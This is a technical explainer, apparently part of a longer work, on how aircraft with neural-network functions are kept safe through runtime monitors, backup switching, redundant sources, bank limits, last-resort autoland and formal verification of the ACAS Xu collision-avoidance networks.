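The rule requires no knowledge of how the network works, because it allows for any command that the network can issue. But a network with a lot of authority can move the aircraft a long way in $T + \delta$ seconds, so the monitor has to switch early. Limiting the bank and descent rate that the network may command lets the monitor switch later and avoids some unnecessary switches.

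ASTM's version has an inner threshold, at which the monitor selects the backup, and outer limits, which the aircraft must never cross. The system has worked if the backup keeps the aircraft within the outer limits, even if the aircraft never gets back inside the threshold. Engineers can use the switching rule to calculate how far apart the threshold and the outer limits should be.

### How much height a pull-up takes

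Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 100 feet per second and its backup pulls up with a net upward acceleration of 2 g. The wings then produce about three times the aircraft's weight, since one part of that lift only holds the aircraft up. The formula used for the go-around gives a height loss of

$$\Delta h = \frac{v_s^2}{2a} = \frac{100^2}{2 \times 64.4} \approx 78 \text{ feet}$$

The aircraft also sinks during any delay before the pull-up. With an automatic system that has a delay of 0.5 seconds, it loses another 50 feet, for a total of 128. If a person needs a further 3 seconds to react, the aircraft loses 350 feet during the 3.5-second delay, for a total of 428.

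An airliner has to pull up more gently. Designers normally build large aeroplanes for a load of 2.5 g with the flaps retracted and 2 g with them extended, including the 1 g that supports the aircraft's weight. At approach speed, the wings would stall before the pull-up added much more than 0.5 g. Some passengers and cabin crew may also be unbelted. The next table repeats the calculation for two gentler pull-ups.

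| Net upward acceleration | Height lost in the pull-up | With a 0.5-second delay | With a 3.5-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 g (a fighter) | 78 feet | 128 feet | 428 feet |
| 0.5 g (a hard pull for an airliner on approach) | 311 feet | 361 feet | 661 feet |
| 0.1 g (a gentle pull) | 1,553 feet | 1,603 feet | 1,903 feet |

Removing the 3 seconds of human reaction cuts the height needed by 70% for the fighter but only 16% for the airliner with the gentle pull, because the airliner uses most of that height to pull out of the descent. A backup for a steeply descending airliner therefore has to start well before the ground is close, however fast its electronics are.

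On a normal approach, automation again does better than the crew. Height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the sink rate, and at 12.4 feet per second a gentle pull-up loses only 24 feet. If the monitor takes 1 second to detect the error, the switch takes 0.5 seconds and the aircraft's path takes 1 second to begin changing, the aircraft sinks 31 feet in that time. An automatic go-around can therefore avoid touching the ground if the error begins at 55 feet or higher. With the crew's 7-second response from the earlier calculation, the error would have to begin at 111 feet or higher.

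The required height of 55 feet applies only if the network's error does not make the aircraft sink faster. If the network could push the nose down at 0.1 g until the switch took effect, the required height would rise to 86 feet. Halving the network's authority to 0.05 g would reduce it to 69 feet.

Every landing passes through these heights, so the monitor cannot forbid them. Its safety limits have to allow contact with the ground, but only on the runway and at a reasonable sink rate. One workable arrangement is a gate at about 100 feet, below which the network may continue only if a source other than the camera confirms that the aircraft is lined up with the runway. If that source indicates otherwise or is missing, the backup begins the go-around while the aircraft can still avoid touching the ground. A failure below the gate may need a function that can finish the landing, which the next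 section covers.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A complete change of controller can be abrupt. Another method leaves the network in control and changes each command as little as possible, and only when the command would take the aircraft towards a limit too fast. It relies on a control barrier function, written here as $b(x)$, which is positive inside the permitted region and zero at its edge. At each step, the system solves

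$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_\text{net}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{b}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

Here $u_\text{net}$ is the network's command, $u^*$ is the corrected one and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. The condition limits how fast $b$ may shrink, and the limit tightens as the aircraft approaches the edge. If the condition always holds, then

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\, e^{-\alpha t}$$

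and $b$ never reaches zero.

If, for example, the aircraft's centre must stay within 50 feet of the centreline on the landing approach, then $b = 50 - y$, where $y$ is its distance from the centreline in feet. With $\alpha = 0.2$ per second, the aircraft may drift outwards at no more than $0.2 \times (50 - y)$ feet per second. A sideways drift of 8.2 feet per second is allowed until the aircraft is 9 feet off the centreline. The system reduces the drift to 5 feet per second at 25 feet and to 2 feet per second at 40 feet.

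If an error began at 100 feet and went uncorrected, the aircraft would drift 67 feet to the side by touchdown and land with its outer wheels in the grass. With this correction, it would touch down about 40 feet from the centreline and keep all its wheels on the pavement. That would still be a poor landing, and a prompt go-around would be better. The method suits limits that an aircraft can safely fly close to, such as a maximum bank angle or the edge of a permitted area.

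The example also leaves out the aircraft's inertia. An airliner changes its sideways speed by banking, which takes time, so a usable barrier function has to include the bank angle and direction of travel as well as the position. Otherwise, there could be times when no command the aircraft can carry out satisfies the condition. Some available command must always be able to keep the aircraft inside the permitted region, so the region depends on the available commands much as a recoverable region depends on its backup.

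Correction can also hide a failure. The network may be wrong throughout the approach while small corrections keep the aircraft within its limits, and a crew that sees a steady flight path has no reason to suspect a fault. Designers can have the system alert the crew or switch to the backup when a correction becomes large or lasts more than a few seconds. The correcting software needs the same level of assurance as the monitor and switch it replaces, because it now protects the aircraft.

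### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The main precedent for automatic switching is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. It contains no machine learning. ASTM's standard gives ground-collision avoidance as an example and treats the pilot as the unassured function. A licence is evidence of training, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness.

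Auto GCAS applies the switching rule with a fixed recovery manoeuvre as the backup. It continually compares the path that manoeuvre would take with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to lose its last chance of clearing the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control when the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain.

Its developers ranked their requirements in a strict order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that pulled up without cause could injure the pilot or hit another aircraft in formation, and pilots who found it a nuisance would switch it off. If the data are too poor for a reliable recovery, the first requirement favours doing nothing, so the system will sometimes fail to save an aircraft.

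Auto GCAS activates so late because of the second rule. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so a system with generous margins would interrupt them constantly. It activates only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This works on the F-16 because the aircraft needs little height to recover. An airliner's backup has to act earlier, but a needless go-around, which uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, is easier to accept than an unwanted 5 g pull during an attack.

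In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn on a training flight in Arizona. The aircraft rolled over and dived while the instructor, in another F-16, called over the radio for a recovery. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student survived. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had publicly counted more than ten pilots saved by the system.

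Those counts are strong evidence that an automatic backup can succeed where a person cannot respond. They do not show how often the system misses a collision or activates unnecessarily, and an airliner's safety assessment would require both rates. Fenn and colleagues also find the evidence for runtime assurance in aviation compelling, but have doubts about using it around learned functions. Auto GCAS works from terrain data and the laws of motion, whereas a landing monitor has to establish where the runway is without relying on the network it checks.

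### Trials around learned functions

In about 2020, Boeing and Collins Aerospace tried the architecture on a taxiing network in a research programme run by the US defence agency DARPA. The network estimated the aircraft's position relative to the runway's centreline from camera images. The engineers put it inside an architecture based on the 2017 edition of F3269, with several different monitors and conventionally developed safety components. In the demonstration, this architecture kept the aircraft safe even though the network had defects. Taxiing is a favourable case because the backup can slow the aircraft and stop it, which it could not do at 100 feet.

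*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns (2022)*, a later conference talk, reported a flight demonstration of runtime assurance applied to a neural network for collision avoidance. Its abstract describes the method as guaranteeing that the network showed no unintended behaviour. Such a guarantee holds only if the monitors check the right conditions and the assumptions behind the backup are correct. The abstract gives no flight hours or error rates.

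In many flight tests, the backup is a person. For example, Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that researchers flew over two decades with a neural network in its control system. The network learned the difference between the engineers' model of the aircraft and how the aircraft actually behaved, and a safety pilot stood by to take over if the network performed badly. EASA's present guidance for frozen models would not cover this network because it kept learning in flight.

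In the best-known recent trials, agents trained by machine learning flew the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new control software. They first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one of them flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA reported 21 test flights over that period. The safety pilots aboard could disconnect the agent but did not have to do so during the dogfights.

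The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the German defence company Helsing followed with a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. Helsing's Centaur agent controlled the aircraft in three flights of simulated long-range combat, with a safety pilot on board. On the last flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D.

These trials show that a learned agent can control a fast aircraft through demanding manoeuvres, but they provide much less evidence about the backup. Even if no safety pilot had intervened in any of 21 flights, the true rate of flights that needed an intervention could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. The crews were also test pilots who expected the agent to do something strange and usually had thousands of feet below them. An airline crew at 100 feet, after years of uneventful approaches, would be a much weaker backup.

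### How switching can go wrong

The most obvious failure is switching too late. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery, but they can easily count the electronic delays and overlook the time the aircraft takes to respond. Jet engines can take several seconds to reach full thrust from a low setting, so a go-around that meets its height requirement when the engines are already turning fast may not meet it when they are near idle. At a sink rate of 100 feet per second, the aircraft descends 10 feet further than calculated for every tenth of a second left out. Designers can address this by measuring the whole sequence in flight, in the worst permitted weight and wind, and adding a margin.

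The backup may also receive the aircraft in a state that it was not designed for. If engineers tested the automatic go-around from banks of up to 10 degrees, and the network has rolled the aircraft to 25 degrees when the monitor acts, the backup starts outside its recoverable region, or at least outside the part that they tested. Limiting the network's bank to 10 degrees solves this more reliably than depending on the backup to recover from steeper banks. Some conditions can impair both the network and the backup. For example, ice that covers the camera window may also be on the wings, where it raises the stall speed and weakens the pull-up.

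Even a good backup can cause a jolt if it starts from outdated commands. It should therefore run in the background and track the aircraft's actual control positions, so that its first command matches them. ASTM forbids harmful transients during a switch and requires the backup's output to be available when the monitor selects it. Fenn and colleagues add that switching at the right places can itself be a safety requirement. Engineers may learn where the network performs badly only while developing it, at a lower level of rigour than the monitor requires. The monitor's rules would then be based on that less rigorous work.

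A fault in a shared sensor can make the monitor and the backup fail together. A Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 after one of its two radio altimeters wrongly indicated that the aircraft was at ground level. The automatic throttle, which used no machine learning, reduced the engines to idle as if for touchdown. The crew noticed the falling speed too late, and nine people died. A landing monitor that relied on that altimeter might register the aircraft as landed and block the go-around. ASTM's input manager is meant to block such faulty data, but it needs something to compare them with, such as the other altimeter, the barometric height or the recent rate of descent.

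Repeated switching is another danger. Suppose the monitor selects the backup when the aircraft is 30 feet from the centreline and restores the network as soon as it is back within 30 feet. If the backup steers towards the centreline and the network is consistently wrong, the two will alternate. If each cycle takes 4 seconds, an airliner on approach descends about 50 feet per cycle while the crew sees it repeatedly change direction. Designers can prevent this by making the conditions for restoring the network stricter, for example by requiring the aircraft to be within 10 feet of the centreline and the network's output to have been acceptable for 10 seconds.

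For a landing, even that is probably too permissive. During a go-around the nose rises and the runway may leave the camera's view, but the corner-finding network described at the start would still return a point inside the picture. If the monitor accepted that point and restored the network, the autopilot could turn back towards the ground. ASTM allows designers to leave the network disconnected when reconnecting it is undesirable. A sensible rule is to keep it off until the aircraft is level at a safe height and the crew selects it again for a new approach. Even a brief glint on the lens would then mean abandoning the approach, but the crew would have time to check for a more serious fault.

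## Keeping the function going when switching off is unsafe

Runtime assurance needs a useful backup, and for some tasks nobody knows how to build one. Engineers often choose machine learning because they could not program the task conventionally. In a 2021 conference paper, *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues relay the view that certification faces a basic obstacle because certified backup controllers will not be able to supervise a complex AI system in every application. They also discuss a taxiing system that slowed or stopped the aircraft as a safeguard, and they rule out that safeguard for functions that must keep working after a failure.

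The paper takes the objection from an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute report (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020, in *AFE 87*). The institute is a research cooperative, and the project's members came from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations. The report makes the narrower claim that a monitor watching the whole system works well only if ordinary avionics could also do the task. For new functions that conventional technology cannot provide, the report calls such monitoring "very difficult" and suggests checking the learned function's internal data instead. It also says that designers who rely on a simpler backup must show that it is sufficient in every situation they anticipate. These claims are based on the judgement of experienced engineers rather than on experimental results.

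The objection applies to only part of the landing example. Conventional autopilots have landed airliners for decades, so flying the aircraft does not require a network. The network finds the runway where no radio beam marks it. Schweiger and colleagues report that when Airbus tested its vision-based system, the aircraft carried safety pilots and had a radio landing beam available as a backup. That backup is available only at airports with such a beam, where the network is least needed.

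### How airliners land in fog

Some aircraft functions must already keep working after a failure close to the ground. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) contains the rules for them, and none of the equipment it describes depends on machine learning.

After a failure, a fail-passive landing system leaves the pilot to continue, while a fail-operational one can finish the landing itself. Fail-operational systems typically have two monitored autopilots, or three that compare outputs. After one failure, such a system becomes fail-passive, so it cannot finish the landing if a second failure occurs. EASA also accepts a hybrid system that pairs a fail-passive autopilot with independent guidance, usually on a head-up display, so that the pilot can finish the landing by hand.

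The equipment an aircraft needs depends on its decision height, by which the crew must either see enough to land or go around.

| Decision height | Landing system | Go-around |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 feet | Fail-passive automatic landing, or head-up guidance for the pilot | Automatic, guided, or flown by hand on suitable instruments |
| Below 50 feet | Fail-operational, either automatic or hybrid | Automatic |
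| None | Fail-operational and automatic, with control or guidance along the runway | Automatic |

An automatic go-around has to remain available until touchdown, and it must not disconnect if the wheels touch the runway during the manoeuvre.

Fail-operational systems for the two lower rows also have an alert height. If a required redundant part fails above that height, the crew goes around, unless the aircraft can revert to a higher decision height. If the part fails below it, the crew ignores the failure and the landing continues. EASA sets a minimum alert height of 100 feet and says it should not normally exceed 300 feet. On the example approach, the aircraft is between 8 and 24 seconds from the ground at those heights.

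The short time is what makes it reasonable to ignore a failure. Suppose each of two independent channels stops at random about once in 10,000 hours. If both are working at 300 feet, the probability that both stop in the next 24 seconds is

$$\left(\frac{24}{3600 \times 10{,}000}\right)^2 \approx 4 \times 10^{-13}$$

If the crew knew only that both channels had worked at take-off ten hours earlier, the probability would be about one in a million. Much of the safety therefore comes from checking the channels at the alert height.

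*ALERT HEIGHT* (PEI_3721, 2020), a post on a pilots' forum, quotes an older edition of the rules that required total loss of the system below the alert height to be "Extremely Remote", which customarily means a probability of less than about one in 10 million per flight hour. That edition also required special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting simultaneously. These would matter for a landing network, because a flash of low sun could make every camera channel flag its output as invalid at once.

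This calculation does not apply to a network's wrong answers. An electronic part that works at 300 feet will probably work for another 24 seconds, but a network receives a different picture at 100 feet and may misinterpret it. A test at the alert height shows that the network is running and that its output agrees with the other sources at that moment. It is little evidence of how the network will interpret the next few hundred pictures.

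Another difficulty is that all the autopilots in a conventional automatic landing may follow the same radio beam, so an error in the beam would affect them all. To guard against this, the ground equipment for landings without a decision height has an integrity objective equivalent to one undetected false signal in 2 billion landings. Showing that rate for a camera-based neural network by testing alone would take about 6 billion landings without a dangerous error, or over 3,000 years for a fleet making 5,000 landings a day. EASA also warns that its material may not suit approach aids other than the radio and satellite landing systems it covers, so a manufacturer that copied the architecture for a camera system could not assume the authority would accept it.

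### What has to survive at 50 feet

Suppose the landing network fails at 50 feet in fog. The aircraft has about 4 seconds plus the flare, perhaps 8 seconds in all, before touchdown. To land, it needs working flight controls, electrical power, a way to reduce thrust, and measurements of its height above the runway, attitude, heading and sideways position. Conventional fail-operational systems already provide all of these except a measurement of sideways position that does not depend on the camera or a radio beam.

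Inertial sensors could replace the network's position estimates for a few seconds. They measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer uses to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from the last trusted position. If the calculated sideways speed is wrong by 1 foot per second, the position error grows by only 8 feet in 8 seconds. A monitor may take a second or more to detect that the network has gone wrong, so the computer has to start from a position stored before then.

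The aircraft must still be steered along the runway after touchdown. If it rolls for another 30 seconds, the same error grows to nearly 40 feet, which would put the left or right wheels about 50 feet from the centreline on a runway that extends 75 feet to each side. Steering therefore needs a working position source or a pilot who can see the centreline.

### Different sources, and how to vote between them

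The most direct way to keep the position available is to obtain it from sources that work by different physical principles.

| Source | What can mislead or disable it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and network | Fog, glare, a dirty window, a similar parallel runway | Training data and evidence that the network is reliable |
| Radio landing beam | Transmitter failure, reflections from aircraft or vehicles | Equipment at every airport |
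| Satellite positioning | Jamming, false signals, disturbances in the upper atmosphere, wrong runway coordinates | Correction services, and a ground station for the most demanding landings |

With three sources, a computer can select the middle value. If the camera puts the aircraft 30 feet to the left of the centreline, the radio beam 1 foot to the right and the satellite system 3 feet to the right, the computer uses 1 foot to the right. The camera's error has no further effect, and the computer can compare the other two sources for the rest of the landing. With only two sources, the computer can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which source is wrong, so the system can disconnect safely but cannot keep operating.

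A third source is harder to find at an airport without a radio beam. An imaging radar that can detect the runway through fog could provide one, but it would add weight, use more power and require more certification work. Inertial sensors can also settle some disagreements between two sources. If the camera shows the aircraft staying on the centreline while the inertial sensors show it moving left at 8 feet per second, the camera is probably wrong. But this does not help with an error present from the start of the approach, such as following a parallel runway.

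Voting fails badly when two wrong sources agree. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the air froze at similar readings on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao. The flight computers accepted the matching readings and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. That incident did not involve machine learning, but a camera and a satellite receiver could also agree on a wrong position if the system compares both with the same incorrect runway coordinates.

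### Whether different networks fail independently

Training three networks, connecting them to the same camera and taking a majority vote would be cheaper, but the benefit depends on how often the networks make the same mistake. If each makes a dangerous error in one landing in 100,000 and the errors are independent, at least two err on the same landing about 3 times in 10 billion landings. If 1% of each network's errors are common to all three, the rate rises to about one in 10 million, over 300 times higher.

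Software engineers had the same hope for conventional programs written by separate teams. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran every program on a million more inputs.

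Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 125 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight failed together on two inputs. The programmers had worked separately but found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three of the programs would have failed, on average, about 19 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, it would have failed about 640 times less often. Critics objected that the programmers were students working on a single problem, so the exact figures may not apply to professional avionics. The experiment still shows that separate development alone does not justify multiplying the programs' failure probabilities.

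Neural networks have more in common than those programs did, because developers often train them on the same pictures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared image classifiers with each other and with people. The networks misclassified the same pictures far more often than chance would explain, even when their architectures differed. The overlap between the networks' errors and people's errors was little above chance. For a landing system, this suggests that a pilot who can see the runway is a more independent check than a second network, provided the pilot has time to make that check.

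More capable models do not necessarily make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Language models are very different from runway detectors, so the percentage does not carry over, but the result is a reason not to treat a different supplier as proof of independence.

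However, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) found in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that image models trained by very different methods made less correlated errors and worked better in combination. Designers can therefore reduce the overlap in errors, for example by varying the training method and data as well as the architecture. They would still have to measure the remaining overlap on landing pictures, but the errors that matter most are too rare to appear often in a test set. Redman and colleagues call voting between two or three "independent" learned functions tempting, but say it is unclear how to ensure enough independence.

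Two networks that share a camera are still useful in a fail-passive design, because a disagreement between them is a good reason to reject both outputs, as the two-network runway sign classifier does. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the landing can safely continue.

### Limiting what the network can do

A designer can also leave the network connected but limit how far and how fast it may move the controls. Ordinary software checks each command and reduces any that exceeds these limits. If the network can command a bank angle of at most $\phi$, it can accelerate the aircraft sideways at no more than roughly $g \tan \phi$. The next table assumes that the aircraft reaches that bank immediately, which overstates the danger slightly. The last column gives the time needed to move the aircraft 20 feet sideways and stop the movement.

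| Largest bank allowed | Sideways movement in 4 seconds | Sideways movement in 8 seconds | Time to correct a 20-foot offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 9 feet | 36 feet | 8.4 seconds |
| 5 degrees | 23 feet | 90 feet | 5.3 seconds |
| 10 degrees | 45 feet | 182 feet | 3.8 seconds |

A bank limit of 2 degrees keeps the wheels on the runway even if the network fails at 100 feet and commands the steepest bank allowed. But it also prevents a working network from correcting a 20-foot offset before touchdown, and a gust could easily cause an offset that large. A 5-degree limit is too high at 100 feet but acceptable at 50, so designers could raise the limit as the aircraft descends.

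Bank limits do little against a slow drift. Even with bank limited to 1 degree, a network can turn the aircraft 2 degrees off the runway's direction in about 15 seconds. Boeing's MCAS had a related weakness because it limited each stabiliser movement but allowed the movement to repeat.

A better limit applies to the accumulated effect. Redman and colleagues describe systems in which the backup is also the main channel and the complex function only improves on it. In the landing example, a satellite-based path could be the main channel, and the network could shift it sideways by no more than 15 feet. If the satellite position is wrong by up to 10 feet, the worst combined error is 25 feet, which keeps both sets of wheels on the pavement. This design depends on the satellite signal, and the network cannot correct a satellite error larger than 15 feet, when its help would be most valuable.

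### Losing capability in steps

A system can keep operating with reduced capability instead of disconnecting. Conventional landing systems do this when they revert to a higher decision height after a failure. The machine-learning landing system could do something similar in fog, with an alert height of 200 feet.

| Position sources that agree | Above 200 feet | Below 200 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Continue to an automatic landing | Continue |
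| Two | Revert to a higher decision height, or go around | Continue with the two |
| None, or only one source left | Go around | Go around if height allows; near touchdown, hold the last trusted path on inertial sensors and land |

The lower right-hand cell is the hardest to justify. It requires the system to land without a current position because a go-around might be worse, and the choice depends on how far the aircraft had drifted when the sources failed. Engineers would need to simulate both actions over the last 50 feet and set the rule beforehand.

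Each extra fallback mode is another state for the crew to recognise and adds transitions for the manufacturer to test. A crew may also expect a protection that is no longer active, as when Air France 447, an A330, lost its automatic stall protection along with its airspeed readings. The display should therefore show what the aircraft can still do, such as "land only with runway in sight", rather than only naming the failed source.

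For some aircraft, EASA accepts a less expensive compromise called "super fail-passive". The system has additional automatic modes, including a go-around, and the manufacturer must demonstrate that a pilot can fly a go-around by hand after the automatic landing fails. The aircraft must be slow and easy to manoeuvre, though experience with some types supports approach speeds up to 140 knots. This design doesn't need a complete second landing channel, but it again relies on the pilot, who must respond while able to see very little.

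### Garmin Autoland as a last resort

A last-resort function has the narrower purpose of landing the aircraft when the normal way of flying it is no longer available. Garmin Autoland does this for light aircraft and small turboprops when the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can start it with one button, or it can start automatically. It chooses an airport based on factors such as fuel, weather and runway length. It then broadcasts its plan, flies a satellite-guided approach, lands and brakes to a stop.

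Garmin Autoland was first certified on the Piper M600/SLS in 2020. Garmin's public descriptions are of conventional automation, with no mention of a learned controller, but Aviation Today reported that Wes Ryan of the FAA called Autoland the closest thing to AI establishing itself in new aircraft systems. Ryan said the key to certifying it was to limit where and how it could be used.

Garmin Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025. McMillin reported in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* that a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. According to King Air Magazine, the aircraft dated from 1984, and a workshop had fitted Autoland only that February.

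Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated. Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025) reported that, according to the operator, they had remained conscious and capable throughout, and that US authorities were reviewing the event. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reported that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The landing is a good demonstration of the equipment in a real emergency, but two capable pilots could have intervened. One success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

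Autoland's drawbacks are acceptable because it is used so rarely. Other traffic has to stay clear, the aircraft blocks the runway after stopping, and the system cannot negotiate with a controller as a pilot would. A mistaken activation would divert an aircraft that has no emergency, so a pilot can disconnect the system.

An airliner could use the same idea after a landing network fails, but only once it has gone around, because autoland needs minutes to select an airport and line up with a runway. At 50 feet, the last resort is the few seconds of inertial guidance described earlier.

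### Automation that never gives up

Autoland has a certified procedure for the emergencies it covers. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA by John Rushby and engineers at Honeywell, addresses what automation should do when no certified procedure is left. It considers an airliner with one pilot and an automated assistant. The pilot may be fighting a cockpit fire when today's automation would disconnect, so the report proposes that the automation should "never give up", even if it has to fly in conditions that nobody could certify as safe.

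One of its examples is the loss of all airspeed readings at high altitude. The recommended response for pilots is to hold pitch and thrust constant. Automation could do the same, and perhaps slightly better, by using the last good airspeed and the current ground speed. Another example is United Airlines flight 232, which lost all its hydraulic systems in 1989. The crew steered with engine thrust and reached the airport at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived. A controller that adapts to the damaged aircraft might manage this too. NASA showed that the basic idea was practical in 1995, when its pilots landed an MD-11 under computer control that used only engine thrust, though the controller was not a learned one.

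Alves and colleagues suggest relaxing the certification requirements for this mode. Air traffic control would treat its activation as a declared emergency, and the automation would try to land as soon as possible instead of continuing to the destination. The argument for relaxing the requirements is strong when nobody would otherwise be flying the aircraft, because the automation then only has to be better than no controller.

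Manufacturers could use the exemption to avoid difficult certification work. If a landing network struggles in haze, a manufacturer might classify haze as an emergency and let an uncertified mode handle it. Rushby calls this a "getout". Regulators could guard against it by requiring certified functions to cover every condition the airline can reasonably expect.

Inadvertent activation, his other concern, is harder to prevent because true emergencies are so rare. The earlier example had about 100 false alarms for each dangerous network error, so an uncertified mode that started at every alarm would mostly be flying healthy aircraft. The mode should therefore start only when more than one source of evidence shows that the certified alternatives, including the go-around, are unavailable.

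The NASA report proposes a separate monitor that checks the aircraft against simple rules for safe flight, such as when the landing gear should be up. Rushby acknowledges that such a monitor still needs an unambiguous picture of the aircraft's situation, and that its false alarms could be dangerous. In the emergencies the proposal is meant for, the sensors needed for that picture may have failed.

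## Checking or correcting a network before flight

Monitors, backups and last-resort modes deal with a wrong output after the network produces it. Engineers can also look for dangerous outputs before the aircraft flies, and either prove that the network never produces them or store a correction for each one. This work has gone furthest with ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because it has only seven inputs and engineers already have a table of the outputs they want.

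### The table and the networks that replace it

Once a second, ACAS Xu selects one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It looks up the answer in tables whose grid Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe as follows:

| Input | Values in the grid |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), $\rho$ | 41 |
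| Direction of the intruder from the aircraft's nose, $\theta$ | 39 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, $\psi$ | 39 |
| Own speed | 12 |
| Intruder's speed | 12 |
| Time until the two lose vertical separation, $\tau$ | 10 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |

For each of the grid's roughly 449 million combinations, the designers calculated the expected penalty of every advisory beforehand, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest penalty. With five penalties per combination and 2 bytes per penalty, the tables take up about 4.5 gigabytes, close to the 4 gigabytes that researchers usually quote (some versions need about 2). A current flight management computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

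Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the tables. The previous advisory and the value of $\tau$ determine which network runs, and that network takes the other five inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. Each has 13,305 weights and biases, so at 4 bytes per weight or bias, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 megabytes.

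The networks match the tables much less closely than their overall accuracy suggests. Boniol and colleagues compared five networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables at 92% to 99% of the points where the answer was "clear of conflict", but at only 57% to 70% of the points where it was a turn. Most grid points need no turn, so overall accuracy hides the more important errors at the points that do.

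Not all of these disagreements are dangerous. For example, a network may output "strong left" where the table has "weak left". When the designers simulated 1.5 million encounters, a network performed better than the table. But an engineer who treats the table as the requirement can't accept a network that departs from it in a third of the situations that need a turn, at least without knowing which ones.

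### What a proof looks like

A formal property is a statement about every input in some region, where a test covers one input at a time. For example: "If an intruder is within 2,000 feet, almost straight ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft, the network never answers 'clear of conflict'." In symbols, with limits chosen for illustration, the region is

$$B = \{\, x : \rho \le 2000 \text{ ft},\ |\theta| \le 3^\circ,\ |\psi - 180^\circ| \le 3^\circ \,\}$$

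and the property is

$$\text{for every } x \in B: \quad \min_{a \neq \text{COC}} c_a(x) < c_\text{COC}(x)$$

where $c_a(x)$ is the cost that the network gives to advisory $a$, and COC is "clear of conflict". So some turn must always look cheaper than carrying on.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement or find an input that breaks it. One common method starts with the lowest and highest value of each input, $l$ and $u$, and calculates limits for each layer in turn. For a layer $Wx + b$, the limits are

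$$l' = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u' = W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

where $W^+$ contains only the positive weights and $W^-$ only the negative ones. These networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the verifier does the same to both limits. If the highest possible cost of one particular turn is still below the lowest possible cost of "clear of conflict" at the output, the property holds.

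The calculated limits always contain the true output range, but they are often too wide. For example, a small network might have one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden units $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output that adds them. Each unit can reach 1, so the calculated upper limit is 2. The real maximum is 1, because the two units are never positive together. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, the verifier splits the input range at zero and repeats the calculation for each half, where one unit is always zero and the upper limit is 1. With five inputs, it keeps splitting the input region into smaller boxes until it has proved the property in every box, found a counterexample or run out of time.

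*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verifies networks of ReLU units, each of which either passes its value on or outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed to one of these two cases, the network is linear, and ordinary linear programming can determine whether it satisfies a given property. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, which gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by letting units break the ReLU rule temporarily while it searches for a solution. It repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough.

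Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units in one layer. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away and never do when it is close and on a collision course. They also showed that the general problem of verifying such properties is NP-complete, so no known method avoids very long run times in the worst case.

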